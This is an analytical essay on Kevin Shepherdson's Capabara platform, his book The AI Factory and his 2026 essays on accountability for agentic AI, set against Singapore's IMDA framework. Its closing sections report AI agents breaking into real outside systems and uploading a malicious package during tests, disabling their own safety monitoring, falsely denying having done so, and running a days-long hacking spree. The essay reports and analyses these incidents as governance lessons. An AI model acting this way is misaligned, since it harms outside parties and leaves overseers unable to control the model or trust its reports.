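Straits Interactive presented Capabara to the press in November 2023. The platform lets people who cannot code build their own AI assistants. At launch it combined a chatbot, a system for searching documents and data protection guidance, and a task manager. Shepherdson wrote that many SMEs were putting confidential information into free chatbots and had no policy on AI use, and he offered Capabara as a safer alternative.

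A user building an assistant starts with a template, according to DPEX Network's *Democratizing AI for Businesses* (2025). The template helps the user write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and lays out the screen that other people will see. The user can upload documents for the assistant to draw on and choose among models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and others.

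For instance, the personnel manager of a small hotel might build an assistant to answer staff questions about leave. In the template, the manager instructs it to answer only from the staff handbook and to refer disputes to the personnel office, and then uploads the handbook. When a cook asks how many days of leave carry over to next year, the system searches the handbook for relevant passages and sends them with the question and instructions to the model, which uses the passages to write an answer. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely because the model is given the relevant text. But the search may pick the wrong passage, and if the handbook is out of date, the answer will be too.

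The company says it does not use uploaded data to train models, and that even administrators cannot read a conversation unless someone shares it with a group. Shepherdson adds that Capabara processes only minimal personal data, such as names and email addresses. That can be true only of account details, since the hotel manager could also upload staff appraisals. Not training on the data prevents one kind of leak, but the model's operator still receives the passages. Capabara is a clone app by Shepherdson's definition, because it reaches other companies' models through their APIs. Whether it is safer than the apps he criticised depends on its contracts and controls, which only the company has described. The company holds the Data Protection Trustmark, which certifies organisations rather than particular products.

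### The "80%" and the meaning of capability

Shepherdson believes that people without technical training should build AI tools because they know the work. A hotel manager, for example, knows what staff ask and which wrong answers would cause trouble. A hired programmer would have to learn this, and many SMEs cannot afford to pay for that. He links this view to the government's idea of the "AI bilingualist", someone who knows both a profession and how to use AI in it.

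He often says that non-technical people make up 80%, but he uses the figure inconsistently. In *The AI Factory* (2025), an essay about his book of the same name, they are 80% of the professionals building AI applications. If that were so, they would hardly need his encouragement to build. In *What I Witnessed at the AI Factory Book Launch* (2025), they are 80% of the workforce. On the book's publicity page (Shepherdson, Chew and Gonzalez, *The AI Factory*), 80% is the share of professionals who merely consume AI, while the other 20% build real capability. He cites no source for any version. His argument requires only that most workers are not programmers, which is true.

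The findings on GPTs are a more serious problem for him. Some creators assumed that the model or OpenAI would remove sensitive data, and did not see this as their own responsibility. When anyone can build an assistant, people can create privacy problems without recognising them.

Shepherdson argues that skill with a tool is not enough. In *Beyond Competency* (2025), he defines competency as an individual's skills and knowledge. An organisation's capability also requires suitable tools, processes, and the flexibility to change them. He describes a multinational company that bought Microsoft's Copilot assistant but did not train staff to use it in their daily work. Staff got poor results, and Copilot exposed sensitive internal data because the company lacked proper governance. In his other example, a law firm began using AI for contract analysis without a way to review the results, and later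 added one.

The distinction is useful because it draws attention to the work that remains after a company buys software. At the hotel, someone has to decide which documents staff may upload, test the assistant, and correct it when the handbook changes. But Shepherdson names neither company and gives no figures, so the examples illustrate his theory but don't test it. He also matches each of the five elements to something Straits Interactive sells or teaches.

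### The Llama Incubator and *The AI Factory*

Capabara won recognition in October 2025 through the Llama Incubator, a programme that Meta ran with the Singapore government to encourage the use of Meta's openly available Llama models. Meta had announced the programme for 100 organisations. More than 100 attended the first workshop in March, and 40 went on to six months of mentoring, according to the government's Economic Development Board (EDB). Together they developed over 30 products.

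Tech Edition's *Meta accelerates AI innovation in Singapore with Llama Incubator Program Demo Day* lists Straits Interactive, CREX and MyRepublic Broadband as the three winners. Each received US$30,000. Shepherdson writes in his essay that the company won among "more than 20 startups" and does not mention the other winners. His number is compatible with EDB's figure of 40, which also included established businesses and public agencies.

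During the programme the company built a Tool Builder Wizard, which guides users through making an application, and a second tool that helps them apply responsible AI practices. According to tech360.tv, the winning entry combined Llama 4 with "patent-pending auto-reasoning logic", a subject Shepherdson took up in 2026. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, cited the company's tools for non-technical professionals in her *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at Meta’s Llama Incubator Demo Day* (2025). The prize is better evidence for Capabara than anything the company has published about itself, but it does not show whether the tools save time or prevent leaks in daily use.

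Less than a month later, on 11 November, Shepherdson launched *The AI Factory*, a guide for SMEs. He wrote it with Celine Chew, the partner he had mentioned to CEO Insights Asia, who is now Straits Interactive's head of learning and development, and Joaquin Jay Gonzalez III, a professor at Golden Gate University. At the launch, Sumitra Iyer recalled watching Shepherdson and Chew present some of the book's ideas in class less than a year earlier, as assignments for a doctorate in business administration.

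The book compares a company's use of AI to a production line. Data, knowledge and prompts are the raw materials, models are the machines, and human experts are the workers. The products are text, insights or automated actions, which then go through quality control. The comparison gives managers a familiar way to ask who checks the output. But spot checks offer less assurance with a language model than with a factory machine, because the machine makes nearly identical parts, while the model may answer one question well and the next one badly.

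The bookseller MPH Online lists *The AI Factory* at 344 pages and names the publisher as Marshall Cavendish, which also published the privacy breaches books. Buyers get a toolkit that includes Capabara's Tool Builder Wizard, so the book also introduces them to the company's software. Ang Yuit, president of the Association of Small and Medium Enterprises, endorsed the book. At the launch, the association announced a partnership with Straits Interactive and SMU Academy to train SMEs in AI.

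## Reasoning methods and responsibility for AI agents, 2026

In July 2025 Shepherdson told New in Asia that he was a doctoral candidate researching AI governance. A year later he was signing essays as "Dr. Kevin Shepherdson". His company's website still left out the title on 4 May 2026 but used it on 13 July, so he probably received the degree around then. Neither New in Asia nor the company's articles name the university or the thesis. The degree may be the doctorate in business administration for which Iyer saw him present coursework.

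### Reasoning-aware AI

At BRAINCON 2026, an AI conference at the Management Development Institute of Singapore, Shepherdson gave a keynote on what his company calls reasoning-aware AI. DPEX Network's *Reasoning, Frugality, and the Future of AI* (2026), the company's own account, describes a system whose "auto-reasoning logic", from the entry that won Meta's prize, breaks a problem into steps and works through them before answering. A second part lets the user choose the reasoning method, such as comparing or evaluating options.

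Suppose a compliance officer asks whether the company may send its customer list to a marketing firm abroad. Under a risk-based method, the model might first list the data, then consider whom a leak could harm, how likely one is and which safeguards would help, before making a recommendation. Under a comparative method, it would weigh sending the list against alternatives, such as having the company keep the list and send the firm's messages itself. Writing out these steps can improve the answer because a language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. The officer can also check the steps, although they may not show how the model reached its answer.

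The first part, reasoning step by step, was no longer unusual by 2026. At the start of 2025, models did this only when a user prompted them to, but most new ones soon did it by default, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*. The choice of method is more distinctive, though a user can also ask for a particular method in an ordinary prompt. The company says it has a provisional patent, which secures an early filing date but does not mean that an examiner has found the invention new.

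DPEX Network reports that auto-reasoning improved performance by about 14% in internal benchmarks, but does not give the tasks, the models or the baseline. If a model had solved 50 of 100 problems, a 14% gain could mean 57 or, if the company meant percentage points, 64. The baseline matters even more, because adding steps to a model that otherwise answers at once is much easier than improving one that already reasons. Without it, readers can learn little from the figure about how the system compares with current models.

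Shepherdson's main message at the conference was that AI's future lies in better thinking rather than bigger models. Google DeepMind's experience suggests otherwise. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the laboratory credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. More computing power does not have to mean a bigger model, because developers also use it to train models to reason and to let them reason for longer. But better thinking at the frontier has still been expensive. Shepherdson's smaller claim, that a business with modest needs may do well with a modest model and good instructions, is easier to defend. He wrote in December 2025 that his company never meant to compete on model size or computing power.

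### From outsourced data to AI agents

In July 2026 Shepherdson turned to agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. He published two essays on consecutive days under the title *The Governance Paradox of Agentic AI*. *Part 1* (2026) starts from a rule he teaches in his data protection courses at SMU Academy: "You can delegate the task, but you can never delegate the responsibility".

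Shepherdson argues that a company using an AI agent remains responsible for the agent's work, just as it would if it outsourced that work to another firm. If a shop hires a payroll firm and the firm leaks the staff's bank details and salaries, the shop is still responsible to its staff, because it collected the data and chose the firm. A person using an ordinary chatbot asks for something and decides whether to use what it produces, whereas a person using an agent sets a goal and the agent makes most of the decisions needed to reach it. Someone must still answer for those decisions, he says, although people are now further from them.

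The comparison is sound but incomplete. A payroll firm has its own legal duties and money, so the shop may be able to recover its losses from it. An agent has neither, which strengthens Shepherdson's case that responsibility cannot pass to it. However, if other companies built the model and the platform, they may share the blame. "The responsibility never leaves the organisation" is therefore a good rule for dealing with customers and regulators, but it does not settle how the businesses should divide the cost.

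Shepherdson rejects the excuse that "the AI decided". People chose the model, its tools and permissions, the system prompt, the constraints and the number of times the agent could retry. He cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a customer relied on a chatbot's incorrect information about refunds for bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website. The case supports his point about responsibility, but the chatbot only gave information and did not plan or carry out a series of actions.

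He goes too far when he adds that an agent simply operates within the environment people designed. The people who set up an agent do not choose each of its actions and may not be able to foresee them. The law firm Rajah & Tann notes that accountability becomes harder when actions emerge from an agent's interactions instead of from fixed logic. "The AI decided" can therefore be a fair description of how something happened, even though it is a poor defence.

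The essay also warns managers against judging agents by demonstrations. Shepherdson borrows the phrase "AI psychosis" from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who thinks chief executives are prone to it because they are far from the final stage of the work. A demonstration uses clean data and a clear goal, while a real office has conflicting goals, changing rules and people who try to trick the system. Shepherdson's example is Klarna, a payments company that promoted its AI assistant as doing the work of hundreds of customer service agents but later brought back more human staff after concerns about quality. He concludes that a job includes judgement and responsibility as well as tasks.

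He applies the same caution to building software without code, which his Capabara platform offers. People who build this way still have to set permissions, manage costs and check results. In his words, "we are replacing programming complexity with governance complexity". This qualifies his argument that the non-technical "80%" should build AI tools.

### Cheap models, less testing and runaway costs

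In the second essay, *Part 2* (2026), Shepherdson argues that AI technology is becoming a commodity, and that expertise, data and governance will set companies apart. He then describes three risks, which he connects to a hackathon he judged for Google's Gemini models. Some demonstrations failed because the teams were using trial versions or had run out of tokens, the small units of text by which providers measure and charge for AI use. Hackathon teams often have limited resources, as he admits, so their failures are weak evidence about how large companies budget, but the risks are plausible even without that evidence.

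The first is what he calls "Cheapest Model Syndrome". A company might demonstrate an agent with a powerful model and then switch to a cheaper one for daily use. The agent may then plan badly or pick the wrong tool, and the company may not notice until something goes wrong. This warning partly conflicts with his keynote two months earlier, which recommended smaller models partly because they cost less. A company can follow both if it tests the cheaper model on its own tasks before switching. For the same reason, a buyer of his reasoning system would need to see the details behind the 14%.

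He also fears that companies will cut back on testing because vendors present agents as self-correcting. He thinks greater autonomy calls for more testing, including tests of unusual cases and deliberate misuse. Errors accumulate over long tasks, which supports his view. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. Retrying may fix some of these errors, but only if the agent recognises them.

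The remaining risk is uncontrolled token use. An agent that keeps retrying keeps using tokens, and it often has to reread its earlier work at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Over ten steps the agent reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000. If failed attempts stretch the task to 20 steps, the total is 210,000, nearly four times as much. Providers may charge less for repeated text, but the cost can still grow quickly. Shepherdson recommends limits on retries, rules for when to stop, and a point at which the agent must turn to a person. These limits also reduce the number of decisions the agent makes without supervision.

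### The discriminatory job advertisement

Shepherdson illustrates responsibility with an agent that writes a job advertisement for a company's recruitment system. The advertisement unintentionally discriminates against older applicants, one of them complains, and a regulator investigates. He lists twelve questions the investigators might ask, from what the original business objective was to who authorised the system's use. He does not answer them, but an invented case shows how they work.

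The investigator starts with the agent's goal, which was to fill a junior sales post quickly and seems harmless enough. The system prompt asks for "an energetic tone that suits a young company", which might have encouraged the agent to favour young people. The investigator then learns that the company switched to a cheaper model in March without repeating the tests. The agent also had a tool for searching old advertisements, several of which asked for "recent graduates". The company had a policy on fair hiring but had not given it to the agent. A filter blocked only explicit age limits, so it let "recent graduates" through. A personnel manager had approved the first ten advertisements and then allowed the agent to publish the rest without review.

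If the company's logs record which old advertisements the agent retrieved, the investigator can run the task again without them, and then again with a different prompt or the earlier model. If the phrase disappears only when the old advertisements are removed, they are the likely source. If the company kept only the final text, it may have to guess the cause. Even complete logs would not fully explain the model's choice of words, but they would show what the company should change.

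The company has to answer for the advertisement in either case. The investigation can help decide who inside the company made a mistake and whether a supplier should share the cost, but it cannot help the people who saw the advertisement and did not apply.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

After this example, the published essay breaks off partway through Shepherdson's sentence about what Singapore has introduced to address such risks. He probably meant the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched on 22 January. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

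IMDA agrees with Shepherdson that people must remain accountable, but its framework starts earlier, with whether a task suits an agent and how much harm the agent could do. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. The recruitment agent could have a lot of freedom in drafting but no permission to publish. IMDA then asks organisations to assign responsibilities, test and monitor their agents, and tell users what the agents can do. It lists biased hiring decisions among the possible harms.

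The framework is also more cautious than the essays about human supervision. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale and tend to trust automated systems too much, so it recommends human approval for important or irreversible actions, and regular checks that this approval still works. In May, two months before the essays, IMDA released version 1.5, which suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. This could show, for example, that a personnel manager who approves 200 advertisements in ten minutes and rejects none is probably not reading them.

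Version 1.5 also distinguishes controls built into a system's structure or rules from instructions in a prompt. The recruitment agent might misread or ignore an instruction not to publish without approval, but it cannot publish if it has no access to the publishing system. Shepherdson includes permissions and guardrails among the choices people make, but he does not rank them by reliability.

### The prediction and the incidents of 2026

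Shepherdson ends by predicting that the next generation of AI incidents will come from agents making "thousands of individually reasonable decisions" that together cause legal, financial or ethical failures, without any malice on the AI's part. In the recruitment case, one agent might write the advert for recent graduates because the post is junior, another might place it on a student website because that is cheap, and a third might rank applicants by how recently they trained. Together, these individually sensible choices would shut out most older applicants.

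IMDA had described similar problems in January. In one example, an agent invents a stock figure and other agents then order too much or too little. In another, agents that manage machines and inventory interact in unexpected ways and cause bottlenecks. The second is closer to Shepherdson's prediction, since the first begins with a plain error. A week after his essays, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said that the errors and risks of agentic AI were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

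The incidents AI companies disclosed over the following months fit only part of the prediction. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

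In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless, with the agents persisting too long with a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Shepherdson was right that serious failures do not require malice. But breaking into a real company's system or switching off safeguards is concerning even if it happens once, unlike reasonable decisions that become harmful only in large numbers. The incidents also count against his claim that agents merely operate within the environment people give them. People made the mistake that connected Claude to the internet, but Anthropic still found fault with what the models did next.

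The incidents do not disprove the prediction either, because AI developers notice and disclose dramatic events, such as a break-in, far more readily than a bias that builds up slowly across thousands of job advertisements. The kind of failure Shepherdson describes might already be happening in ordinary companies where no one has examined the decisions together.

### Answering for harm and preventing it

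Shepherdson's rule identifies who is responsible after something goes wrong. This can encourage prevention, because a company that expects to be held responsible for its agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent. But the rule does not stop an agent while it is acting. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that governance based on compliance fails once systems make opaque decisions as they run. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* warns that a company may document its framework meticulously and still have little influence on the conduct that causes the loss.

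Speed is part of the difficulty. An OpenAI agent went on a hacking spree for days before company officials noticed, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough when AI starts acting* (2026). OpenAI was clearly responsible for the agent, but that didn't end the spree any sooner, whereas an alarm or an automatic stop might have.

The same is true of the other incidents. Anthropic could have prevented the break-ins by checking that its test systems had no route to the internet. The OpenAI cases expose a further weakness in Shepherdson's investigation, because his twelve questions assume the logs are intact. If an agent can change its own monitoring, it can damage the evidence investigators need, and its account of what happened may be false. A company should therefore keep logs and monitoring controls on a separate system that the agent has no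 permission to alter.
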